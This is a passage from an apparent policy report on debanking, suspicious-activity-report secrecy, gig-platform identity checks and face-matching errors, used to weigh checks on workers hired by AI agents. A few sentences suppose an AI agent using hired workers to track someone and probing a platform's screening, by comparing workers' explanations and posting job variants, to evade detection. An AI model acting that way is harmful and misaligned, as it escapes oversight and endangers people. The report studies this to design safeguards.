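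A more basic problem with the surveys is that "unprofitable" and "too expensive to check" can be the same reason. In the worked example, the bank made $5,000 a year before allowing for a fine. If a regulator's warning led it to spend $10,000 more on monitoring, it would lose money on the customer even with no risk of a fine. The bank could then truthfully say it closed the account for "lack of profitability", and a researcher would not count the AML rules as a cause. The most common answer in Borchert and colleagues' survey combined the two reasons. The Financial Stability Board's figure of 20% is therefore probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

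Comparing HSBC's penalty with its total assets also understates the penalty, which was about 12% of the bank's profit that year. A manager deciding whether to keep some remittance firms as customers would compare the penalty with the profit from those firms, which was tiny.

Nance and colleagues' case is stronger on total remittances. They acknowledge that remittances might have grown even faster without de-risking, but the collapse that critics predicted did not happen. The later study of exporters weakens their wider claim about economic damage. It found lasting harm to firms in countries where payments as a whole continued, so a rising worldwide total does not rule out small firms losing their export business.

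Artingstall and colleagues' interviews in Britain support a position between the two sides. They found few banks that had banned a whole sector solely because of AML concerns. They described a "perfect storm" of higher capital requirements, compliance costs, regulators' actions and pressure from correspondent banks. This combination seems the most plausible cause. AML rules made some customers not worth keeping, mostly where profits were already thin. The damage was severe for some firms, towns and small countries, but too small or too scattered to show up clearly in world totals.

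### What would carry over to gig platforms

The worked example's arithmetic would also apply to gig platforms, with even smaller margins. Suppose a worker does ten $25 jobs a year and the platform keeps 20%, or $50. If the worker's documents are unusual and an employee spends $30 worth of time checking them, the platform has $20 left. With a possible fine of $10 million for missing an AI proxy, the platform should refuse this worker unless it thinks the chance of a fine is below 1 in 500,000. Nobody could estimate such a small chance reliably, so a cautious platform would refuse.

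Most workers would pass an automatic check that costs a few cents, and the platform would keep them. It would lose money on those whose cases need human review, such as refugees, people whose names appear differently on two documents, and people from countries its software treats as risky. As in banking, the platform could exclude these groups without deciding to.

Payment companies could also put pressure on platforms, as large banks did on small ones. Many platforms depend on a few payment companies. If one of those companies decided that jobs posted by AI agents were too risky, the platforms that used it might have to drop those jobs, even if the law allowed them.

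A gig platform differs from a bank in other respects. Banks in the 2010s were also adjusting to new capital rules and a financial crisis, so we can't use their record to predict how many workers a platform would turn away. A money-transfer firm brings a bank thousands of senders whom the bank never meets, while a platform deals with each worker directly and can see the job. A bank that drops its remittance customers gives up a sideline, but a platform that refuses everyone from a large country may be unable to fill its jobs. This gives the platform some reason to be careful about whom it refuses, though not much when plenty of other people are waiting for work, as on RentAHuman.

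The banking record also suggests that punishing only serious failures may not prevent needless refusals. Regulators imposed their largest fines on banks that had broken the rules knowingly or for years, yet other banks closed accounts as if a single mistake could ruin them. Platforms would probably do the same unless the law specified exactly which checks were enough and protected platforms that had carried them out. Even then, a platform would lose nothing by refusing a worker who was expensive to check, so the law would also need to penalize needless refusals.

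## Why people lose bank accounts and what they are told

When Barclays tried to close Dahabshiil's account, the money-transfer company could afford to go to court. Most people who lose a bank account can't, and many never learn why they lost it. A gig worker whom a platform suspected of working for an AI system would be in much the same position as those people.

### From an alert to a closed account

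Suppose Marcus runs a food truck in Ohio, takes most of his money in cash, and deposits between $8,000 and $9,900 every week. Splitting up deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold for cash reports is a crime called structuring. The bank's software can't tell whether Marcus is avoiding the report or his truck just earns that much, so it raises an alert.

An employee reviews the alert. She could phone Marcus and ask where the cash comes from, but his answer would be hard to verify, and the bank risks more by missing a criminal than by reporting an innocent cook like Marcus. She files a suspicious activity report (SAR). Anthony lists deposits close to $10,000 among the most common reasons for these reports.

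Marcus keeps selling lunches, so the pattern continues and the bank files a second report, then a third. According to the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group that Anthony quotes, a customer generally counts as high-risk once a bank has reported him for structuring, and government examiners start asking why he still has an account. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* says that filing a SAR "has never been a neutral act", because the bank is formally acknowledging a higher risk of crime. If Marcus turned out to be laundering money, the reports would prove that the bank had suspected him and kept him as a customer anyway. Anthony puts the possible fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

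Eventually the bank decides that a food truck's account isn't worth the trouble and gives Marcus 30 days to move his money. An investigator may never have read the reports. The bank can close his account without believing that he broke the law, as long as it thinks ruling that out would cost too much.

His next bank may learn of the suspicion. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud* that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has issued guidance widening the legal protection for banks that share information about fraud, and that two other regulators encouraged banks in July 2026 to follow it. Sharing makes it harder for a fraudster to move from bank to bank, but it can also pass one bank's mistake on to others.

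### Why the bank says so little

American law forbids a bank to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report or to disclose anything that would reveal one. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four banking regulators also signed, explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file.

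These are good reasons when the customer is a criminal, but an innocent customer may lose the chance to clear up a simple misunderstanding. Anthony adds that customer-service staff may not be allowed to know why the bank closed an account, so phoning them is often useless.

The Senate Banking Committee minority staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025) collects complaints from customers who lost access to their money. One man deposited a cheque from his employer at Discover Bank and moved the money to his savings account at another bank. Discover then locked his account. An agent told him that the transfer could have triggered fraud detection, that he couldn't appeal and that he would get his money after 60 days. A Citibank customer who faced a wait of 30 to 60 days for $23,000 expected to lose their home before the cheque arrived. The staff published only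 the customers' side, and some customers may have left out facts that would explain the bank's decision.

The secrecy law lets banks say more than they do, because it protects the report but not the facts behind it. According to the joint statement, a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions. It may also tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, even if the customer could then guess that a SAR exists. Marcus's bank could therefore tell him that his cash deposits were the problem, as long as it didn't reveal that it had reported them.

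FinCEN and the other regulators said they were clarifying the law, not changing it, so a bank that cited SAR secrecy as its reason for giving no explanation was probably being more cautious than it had to be. That caution is understandable, because a bank can face sanctions for revealing a SAR, no general American rule requires it to explain a closure, and a specific explanation gives the customer something to dispute.

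### Two diagnoses

Researchers and officials disagree about why banks drop customers in the first place. Anthony sorts closures into four types:

- Governmental: officials tell a bank to close an account, or their rules make the customer too expensive or risky to keep.
- Operational: the bank has business reasons of its own, such as unpaid overdrafts, a broken contract or bad publicity.
- Political: the bank objects to the customer's political beliefs.
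- Religious: the bank objects to the customer's religion.

He reviews publicly known cases and concludes that most are governmental. Some are direct, as in 2018, when New York's financial regulator urged banks and insurers to review their ties with the National Rifle Association. Others are indirect, like Marcus's.

Anthony also finds that some well-known claims of political or religious bias look weaker on inspection. When the conservative commentator Michael Knowles had trouble receiving payments, he blamed his opinions, but a day later he said the cause was "a government administrative error". Bank of America closed the accounts of a Christian charity working in Uganda, and it later emerged that one account served a debt-collection agency that the charity hadn't disclosed to the bank.

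Public cases are a poor sample, though, because a customer who loses an account over repeated overdrafts rarely makes the news. Anthony thinks such closures are probably more common than the controversial ones, so his "majority" is only a majority of publicised disputes.

Anthony's conclusion also depends on a very broad definition of governmental account closures. He counts a closure as governmental if the bank acted because anti-money-laundering checks cost too much, even if no official had heard of the customer. He also sometimes has to infer the bank's motive. Banks reportedly closed more than 300 accounts associated with the Trump Organization after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Anthony thinks they were reacting to investigations of Trump and his associates. That is plausible, but he bases it on the timing and has no evidence from inside the banks.

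President Trump ordered an investigation of debanking in August 2025, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. It collected about 50,000 documents and reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), which summarises the agency's announcement.

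The OCC (2025) reported in its preliminary findings that banks had restricted services to coal companies, gun makers, private prisons, tobacco sellers and adult entertainment, often under policies meant to avoid "reputation risk", the bad publicity a controversial customer might bring. One bank restricted activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Some policies could also trigger a closer review of any customer who had received bad press.

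The final report, in October 2026, added individual cases, which Brown (2026) describes in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*. PNC refused a credit line to a media company after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun-rights group and groups that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined to serve a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from the bank's records.

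Anthony had written in January 2026 that political and religious debanking "appear to be almost nonexistent". The OCC's cases make that claim look too strong, at least for organisations. But the OCC couldn't determine how common such refusals were, and it didn't establish in every case that politics was the cause. For example, staff at TD Bank raised concerns about an anti-immigration charity's views when it applied for a pandemic relief loan, but the charity withdrew its application because it didn't qualify.

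The preliminary findings also use "restriction" loosely, including policies that only required a senior employee's approval. Many of the restrictions concerned business finance, such as loans for Arctic drilling, so they are little help in explaining why a food-truck owner would lose a current account.

The OCC was also in an awkward position, because it was investigating the effects of reputation risk, a concept that regulators had themselves used. Its preliminary findings list the banks' policies but don't examine whether pressure from regulators produced them. However, the agency's head, Gould (2026), acknowledged in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* that both regulators and banks had used reputation risk as a pretext. JPMorgan agrees that years of regulatory scrutiny made banks too cautious.

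Part of the dispute is about what banks should be free to do, and agreeing on the facts may not settle it. JPMorgan announced in 2019 that it would stop financing private prisons, after protests that reached its chief executive's home. Anthony calls this operational debanking and thinks a bank should be free to do it. The OCC treats similar policies as unfair restrictions on lawful business.

The better evidence on ordinary customers comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gathered data from 34 firms for a 2023 report. The FCA's *UK payment accounts access closures update* repeats the report's main finding that inactive accounts and concerns about financial crime were by far the most common reasons for refusing, suspending or closing an account. This fits Anthony's emphasis on anti-money-laundering rules better than the OCC's emphasis on reputation. But the firms supplied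 the reasons themselves, and the OCC warns that a bank can use compliance as a "pretext".

### What the numbers can show

People who doubt that political debanking is common often cite a Reuters review of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Reuters found 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts since 2012, of which 35 (about 0.4%) contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". According to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025), none of the 35 offered proof.

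This shows that few complainants suspected political or religious bias, at least in those words. A complaint that mentioned only "Muslim" wouldn't have matched. But it is much weaker evidence about the banks' motives, because customers can't complain about a motive nobody has told them. Brian Knight, a lawyer at the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, made this objection to Reuters. The JPMorgan case supports him, since even the bank's records no longer mentioned the retailer's politics.

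The Senate staff counted 8,056 complaints about improper closures in only three years. The count is presumably this high because they included complaints without a detailed account. More than half of these complaints concerned JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Citigroup. The staff, who work for the committee's Democrats, call these banks the "primary agents of debanking". But the biggest banks also have the most customers, and the staff don't compare complaints with the number of accounts, so these banks may not close accounts at a higher rate than others. The staff also suggest that debanking could affect millions of people, but they are guessing from the small share of unhappy customers who usually complain.

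Complaints are more useful for learning how banks treat customers after deciding to close their accounts. McCarthy, a founding member of the consumer bureau, says of the complaints in American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* that "although the numbers are low, the fact patterns are consistent". Customers repeatedly describe getting no explanation and waiting a long time for their money. Complaints can't show how many closures were mistakes, because a fraudster can write the same letter as an honest customer and banks keep their reasons private.

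Surveys reach people who never complained. Chouhoud (2023), in *Banking While Muslim*, asked Americans whether they had ever had difficulties with a financial institution, such as a refused application, a closed account or a payment under investigation. Among Muslims, 27% said yes, compared with 12% of the general public. Within the general public, 23% of Black Americans and 11% of white Americans said yes.

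Among people who had experienced banking problems, 24% of Muslims said the bank had told them that a keyword in a transaction was a red flag, compared with 4% of the general public. For restrictions on international transactions, the figures were 29% and 2%. Chouhoud acknowledges that Muslims may make more of the kinds of payment that banks scrutinize regardless of who sends them. Anthony thinks geography is a more likely explanation than religion, because many Muslims send money to family in countries that banks consider risky.

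Muslims born in the United States reported problems more often than those born abroad (35% against 12%). This fits the geographical explanation badly, because immigrants seem more likely to have close family overseas. Chouhoud can't say whether American-born Muslims really have more trouble or are quicker to recognise unusual treatment. The survey is good evidence that Muslims perceive more problems, and reason enough to test banks directly, but it doesn't establish why they do.

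Among people who had reported a banking problem, 64% of Muslims and 26% of the general public had difficulties with business accounts. Later writers have sometimes misread the original study. Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative, for example, omits that restriction and says that Muslims were more than twice as likely as the general public to have these difficulties.

The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that British firms reported ending 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, about ten times the 45,091 of 2016/17. A researcher at the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, told reporters that nobody believes another 453,000 people are financial criminals. UK Finance, which represents banks, replied that banks close a small proportion of accounts, and only after extensive review, according to GB News' *Debanking skyrockets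 to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*.

Neither of them gave an error rate, and one can't be calculated from the data. The figures count relationships, so a person dropped by three firms could appear three times. The increase probably reflects some mix of more fraud, better detection, more reporting and greater caution. To estimate how many closures were wrong, an independent reviewer would have to investigate a random sample of files.

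### Remedies under trial

The American reforms mostly address political bias. The 2025 executive order required regulators to look for past or current policies that could have led to debanking, and to respond with measures such as fines. Regulators also had to search their complaint data for unlawful religious discrimination by February 2026, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Trump Administration's Debanking Initiative* (2025) explains. In 2026, three regulators adopted rules that bar them from pressing banks to drop customers over their views, or solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular. These rules would have limited a program like Operation Choke Point, but they wouldn't help Marcus, whose bank dropped him over cash deposits.

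The joint statement on SARs is more relevant to him. It allows the bank to explain but doesn't require it to. *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that the statement also gives banks no blanket protection if they say too much. Sidley still thinks banks will find silence harder to defend, because they can no longer cite SAR secrecy as the reason for it to an examiner or a court.

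Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to go further and require explanations. Anthony would repeal the secrecy law so that a bank could reveal the SAR itself, but he opposes forcing banks to explain. He expects customers to avoid banks known for not explaining closures. That seems optimistic, since few people choose a bank by how it closes accounts, and someone whom several banks have turned away has little choice.

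FinCEN has also tried to reduce the amount of reporting. Greene's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports* reports that FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to four questions about SARs in October 2025. The Treasury Secretary said the answers would cut banks' costs without making the reports less useful to police. In 2026 FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and to apply the requirements to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Fewer reports should mean fewer customers with a record of suspicion, although the wider sharing of fraud data could offset this.

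Britain has gone further in requiring banks to explain their decisions. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, a bank or payment firm must give 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract, up from two months. It must also give reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The customer can then take the decision to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. Banks must also give reasons when they refuse somebody a basic account, according to A&O Shearman's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*.

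The British rules cover only contracts made on or after the day they took effect, so most existing customers have to rely on the old rules. Among other exceptions, they also exempt closures that a firm considers necessary to prevent financial crime, according to Wellway's *New Rules Aim to Curb Sudden Bank Account Closures*. Since financial crime is one of the two most common reasons that firms give, many customers who most need an explanation may not get one. The translator in Leeds, whose bank became suspicious of her small foreign payments, could easily be one of them.

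### Appealing against a flag for working with an AI system

Suppose a student called Priya accepts $25 to photograph the entrance of an office building on three mornings. A month later, the gig platform decides that an AI agent was using several workers to track somebody who works there. It suspends Priya, and the company that handles its payments freezes her balance. To appeal, she would need several things that bank customers often lack:

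- The platform would have to tell her which job caused the problem and what it suspects. She can't answer a notice that mentions only "suspicious activity".
- The appeal would have to ask a question she can answer. Priya can't prove that the job was harmless, because she never knew what the poster wanted. She can show the description she accepted and the messages she received. The platform should therefore decide what she knew separately from whether the job was part of a harmful plan.
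- A person who didn't make the original decision would have to review it, with the power to reverse it.
- She would need her pay for finished work, and access to the rest of her balance unless a court or the police had a reason to freeze it.
- If she won, the platform would have to correct the record with any company that had received the flag.

All this would cost a platform far more than it earned from a $25 job, so few would offer it voluntarily. At the February 2025 hearing on debanking, the head of a cryptocurrency company that had lost its bank account agreed with Senator Elizabeth Warren that people who wrongly lose accounts deserve an appeals process (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The two rarely agree, which suggests that a right of appeal might attract wider support than most changes to these rules.

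Investigators would probably want secrecy in cases involving AI proxies too. If a platform told Priya exactly what had triggered its screening, she could repeat it to the agent, deliberately or not. An agent that had hired dozens of workers could compare the explanations they received and write its next jobs to avoid detection.

But secrecy would probably achieve less here than in banking, because an agent can post many versions of a job and learn a good deal from which ones the platform blocks. Silence also has a drawback when the helper is unwitting, because Priya would have every reason to stop working for the agent and hand over its messages if somebody told her what was going on. Banks already give similar warnings to "money mules", people who move stolen money for somebody else, sometimes without knowing it. The joint statement confirms that a bank may warn a customer who could be taking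 part unknowingly.

Warning a knowing helper, however, could give that person time to destroy evidence, and the platform may not know which kind of helper it is dealing with. It could be allowed to delay an explanation for a few weeks while the police investigate, if a judge or another outsider approved the delay and it expired automatically. Priya would then get the facts about her own jobs but not the details of the detection system, much as bank customers can now learn about suspicious transactions but not about a SAR.

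The American ban on disclosing SARs applies to financial institutions, so a gig platform that isn't one could give Priya this explanation today. The ban might cover the payment company, which might never have seen the job description. Even if the platform restored her account, she might still not be able to receive her wages until the payment company reviewed its own decision.

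## What identity checks do to gig workers

Gig platforms, like payment companies, check workers' identities and can cut off their income. Some platforms have run these checks long enough to have a record of mistakes. They built them to catch impostors and people without permission to work. A check aimed at AI proxies would probably use the same documents, cameras and software.

### How a platform checks a worker

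Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes a fairly thorough identity check. A new driver or courier must supply a photo ID, a Social Security number and a profile photo, and pass a criminal background check. Uber compares the Social Security number with tax records, and its software and staff judge whether the profile photo is genuine and matches the ID.

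After sign-up, the app still requests selfies from workers at unpredictable times and compares them with their profile photos. In an older engineering post, Uber explained that its Microsoft software gave each pair of faces a confidence score, and a low score could lead to a request for another selfie. Uber also requests selfies more often when it detects signs of account sharing, such as several devices using one account.

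If a worker's face doesn't match their profile photo, Uber temporarily blocks the account and may close it after a review. Honest workers can also fail the check. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* mentions poor lighting, a badly framed face and an out-of-date profile photo as possible causes. Uber Eats also sends staff to restaurants to check couriers in person. According to Uber, a courier who refuses temporarily loses access to their account, and one who has left their ID at home also can't work for a while.

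Online platforms run similar checks. Scale AI's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers who write and rate material for training AI models. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the company, which it describes in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm, and the complaints allege that the company repeats these checks without explanation. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that workers agree to its practices. Such agreement is weak evidence of free consent when refusing means losing the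 work. No regulator has found wrongdoing.

### People who can't pass

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Its 2025 Global Findex survey found that 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money provider, slightly fewer than the 1.4 billion FATF cited. A worker without proof of identity may fail the identity check, and one without an account may have no way to be paid.

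These figures don't show how many people the checks keep out of gig work, because many of those without papers are children and many people in both groups have no smartphone. But the two groups probably overlap a good deal with the people who depend on gig platforms, because poor people and migrants are more likely both to lack papers or accounts and to need work that doesn't require references or an interview. In the United States, platform workers are disproportionately Black or Latino and live in poorer households, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2025). Platforms are the main source of income for about 31% of them, and for 42% of those on low incomes.

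Other people can prove who they are but aren't allowed to work. BBC News' *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* explains that asylum seekers in Britain generally can't work for their first 12 months there. British law extended right-to-work checks to gig platforms on 1 October 2026. The law firm Howes Percival says penalties can reach £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat. Like the banks that feared fines, a platform may refuse couriers whose papers are unclear.

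A check for AI proxies wouldn't need to include immigration status, and a privacy-preserving credential could leave it out. But a platform that already examines passports and visas is likely to check immigration status at the same time.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang's case

Manjang, who is Black, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to HR Magazine, the app began asking for selfies in March 2020. It repeatedly failed to recognise him, although his appearance hadn't changed, and kept asking for more selfies. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform because of "continued mismatches". The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* says Uber hadn't told him it was closing his account and gave him no effective way to challenge the decision.

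Manjang brought a discrimination claim in October 2021, with money from the Commission and his union. He argued that the software was less likely to recognise Black workers. Microsoft had admitted in 2020 that its face recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. Uber asked the employment tribunal to throw out the claim. The law firm BCLP (2024) reports that Uber blamed the lockout on human error, not the software, and said the error had nothing to do with race.

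The tribunal refused to throw out the claim and scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024. Uber and Manjang settled in March 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the software was biased. By then Uber had restored Manjang's account without fully explaining why.

Uber told BBC News that its checks include "robust human review" (*Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*). In 2021 it said that disputed matches often went to a panel of three people, and sometimes to a second panel, Biometric Update reported. But if Uber's argument to the tribunal was right, a person made the mistake that led to Manjang losing his account. Human review therefore doesn't guarantee that honest workers keep their accounts.

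### How often face matching fails

Face-matching software can accept an impostor (a false match) or reject the real account holder (a false non-match). The platform sets the minimum confidence score for a match, and a higher minimum keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest workers.

*Demographic Effects* (2019), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) long-running evaluation of face recognition, covers tests of 189 algorithms. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and were higher for women than men and for the very old and very young. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With poorer photos taken at border crossings, the software was more likely to reject people born in Africa or the Caribbean, especially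 older people.

The largest gap NIST found therefore makes it easier for an impostor to use some people's accounts. Manjang complained about a different problem, difficulty using his own account, which the smaller gap makes more likely for some people.

NIST grouped people by race or country of birth, but *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) measured skin tone directly. People with darker skin took longer to get through the systems and got lower match scores, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the camera. The effect is therefore likely to be worse for couriers who take their selfies on cheap phones at night.

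Face recognition has become much more accurate. In NIST's tests of searches through large databases, the failure rate fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. Gig platforms mostly compare one face with one stored photo, and in NIST's tests of that task, the best systems now wrongly reject well under 1% of pairs of photos of the same person. But those tests use official photos rather than workers' selfies, and Uber's description of its checks doesn't include an error rate.

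A small error rate can still affect many people. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 0.1% of selfies from honest workers, and a platform checks 2 million workers once a day. That is 2,000 mistakes a day. If second attempts and human reviewers fix 95% of them, the platform will lock out 100 honest workers a day.

The number of checks matters as much as the error rate. If each check is independent and has a 0.1% chance of a false rejection, a worker who takes 12 a year has a 1.2% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999¹²). With 250 checks a year, the chance is about 22%, or about 53% for a worker whom the software wrongly rejects three times as often. In June 2025, Just Eat promised British ministers that it would move from monthly to daily face checks, according to the government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working* (2025).

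Real errors aren't independent, though. A worker with a bad profile photo may fail repeatedly while most others never fail. So fewer workers fail than these figures suggest, but each of them fails much more often.

### What surveys and city records show

Platforms call removing a worker "deactivation". Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023 for *The Gig Trap* (2025), and 40 had lost an account at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the company eventually cleared them. A third had received no explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal.

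Records from Chicago seem to show the opposite. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that platforms there have removed more than 30,000 drivers and reinstated fewer than 4% of them. But the Texas and Chicago figures measure different things. The Texas survey wasn't a random sample and could easily have missed people who lost their accounts for good and gave up gig work. The Chicago figure presumably includes many drivers who never appealed, and the low reinstatement rate could mean either that most removals were right or that appeals rarely work. Both figures cover removals for any reason, including theft and unsafe driving, so neither gives an error rate for identity checks.

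Gregory Hardin's case shows how such an error could happen. He told Walk-Morris that Uber deactivated him after he logged in on a new iPhone. A new phone can look like a second person using the account, one of the signs Uber says it watches for. Several other drivers in the Chicago area got their accounts back only after a television station took up their cases, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Uber may have reinstated them to avoid bad publicity, but it was at least willing to have them back.

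Even a short lockout can do lasting damage. A delivery worker called Lucy M. lost her account for a week because the platform wrongly believed she hadn't completed a delivery. The work was her only source of income, and she fell behind on rent. In the Texas survey, 44 of the 127 workers said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency. Online workers are often in a similar position. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 Americans who do data work for AI companies, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance.

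### Renting somebody else's account

Some workers who can't get an account, or can get only a badly paid one, use someone else's. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the trade in such accounts on platforms that hire people to train AI. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a European or American account is worth far more than an Indian one. Outlier's sister company Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, and many of the people offering to work on other people's accounts were Kenyan.

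AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as account buyers and account holders. When one of them advertised for somebody to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, a worker replied that his current account holder, in Canada, let him keep half. On these terms, the account holder takes half or more of the pay without doing the work. Another reporter paid $100 for an account and never received it, because the seller kept asking for more money. Somebody cheated this way can hardly complain to the platform, since renting or buying an account breaks its rules.

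A worker who rents an account loses a large part of the wage and all protection, but renting can still be better than the alternatives. One seller claimed that his account paid $35 an hour. A worker who kept 40% of that would earn $14, close to the median of $15 that the American data workers reported and probably well above what Outlier pays in Kenya.

When someone works through an account verified with another person's documents, the platform doesn't know who is doing the work. If that work turned out to be part of a harmful plan, investigators would start with an account holder who might never have seen the job. A stricter check can also make verified accounts more valuable.

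The investigation can't show how common this is, since it rests on conversations with a small number of people in online groups. Outlier says it verifies every worker and investigates suspicious accounts. It does catch some, and one organiser complained to the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Couriers rent accounts too. A gig-work specialist told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants often do this, and that friends sometimes lend them accounts for free. Personnel Today reports that delivery companies in Britain have removed thousands of people over account sharing, and that the government has agreed to tell the companies where it houses asylum seekers. Uber presents its selfie checks as a way to protect customers, but they now also help enforce immigration law. Civil-liberties writers warn about checks being extended to new purposes in this way.

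### The right to an explanation and a human decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives gig workers, including the self-employed, some rights that bank customers often lack. A person, not software, must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or pay compensation.

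The directive also bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of faces. Platforms may still compare a selfie with the same worker's stored photo, so checks like Uber's can continue.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Where a country has missed that deadline, workers generally can't use the directive against a private platform yet. They can still rely on the EU's data-protection law, which restricts decisions made by software alone. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that law to several drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Human review under the new rules could be just as symbolic if reviewers have only a few seconds per case or no real power to disagree with the software.

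American gig workers' rights depend on where they live. Uber's policy for Colorado promises drivers written notice, 30 days to appeal and normally an answer within 14 days. That is much better than no answer, but 14 days can still be too long, since Lucy M. was in trouble after seven. Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that makes an appeals process possible for rideshare drivers.

Companies are fighting some of these laws in court. Uber, Instacart and Amazon have sued New York City over a law that would make them more open about why they remove delivery workers, according to Lebowitz's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026). A court has blocked a municipal law that would stop Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without notice or an investigation, and unions have asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Unions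 Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

### The platforms' reply

Uber argues that customers deserve to know who is driving them or coming to their door. Without repeated checks, a driver it had banned for assault could return on a friend's account. British ministers add that illegal working drives down honest couriers' pay and exposes the people who do it to exploitation. Some account holders keep half the wages of the person working on their account, which suggests that the concern about exploitation has some basis.

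Workers need protection from customers as well. Uber recorded 24,000 assaults and threats of assault against its drivers between 2017 and 2020, according to *The Gig Trap*. This is a good argument for checking the people who order the work, which the third view also recommends for AI agents.

The strongest cases for checking remote workers involve North Korea, which sends IT workers abroad or online under false identities to earn money for its government. In 2022 the American government warned that some earned more than $300,000 a year, often by taking freelance jobs through other people's accounts. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. They used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her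 home to make the workers appear to be in the United States.

An employer that doesn't check who it is hiring could give a hostile government access to its systems. That harm is much more serious than an unverified courier delivering food, and it justifies careful checks for jobs with access to sensitive data.

But these workers often got past employers' existing checks. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity and an altered photo. He passed a background check and four video interviews. The company caught him when his new work laptop started loading malicious software.

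Of the roles in the scheme, Chapman's is the closest to that of an AI proxy. She received laptops and handled pay for workers who couldn't appear in person, as someone might for an AI system. An identity check on her would have confirmed her real name and address.

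## What identity checks do to users of cloud and AI services

Foreign hackers rent American servers, much as North Korean IT workers borrow American identities, because activity that seems to come from inside the United States attracts less suspicion. Since 2021 the American government has been trying to make cloud companies identify these customers, and some AI companies have begun asking users for passports. Both checks apply to people who run software rather than people who do errands, so they give some idea of what checks on the operators of AI agents would be like.

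### The draft rule on foreign cloud customers

President Trump's 2021 order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which hackers linked to Russia got into American government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. According to Allison and Triolo, cloud companies objected to the order and work on it stalled. The Commerce Department resumed work alongside President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and published a draft rule in January 2024.

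The first part of the draft would make American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, verify every foreign customer. The companies would have to collect each customer's name, address, phone number, payment details and IP address, and try to establish who ultimately owns the account. They would have a year to set this up, according to Mondaq.

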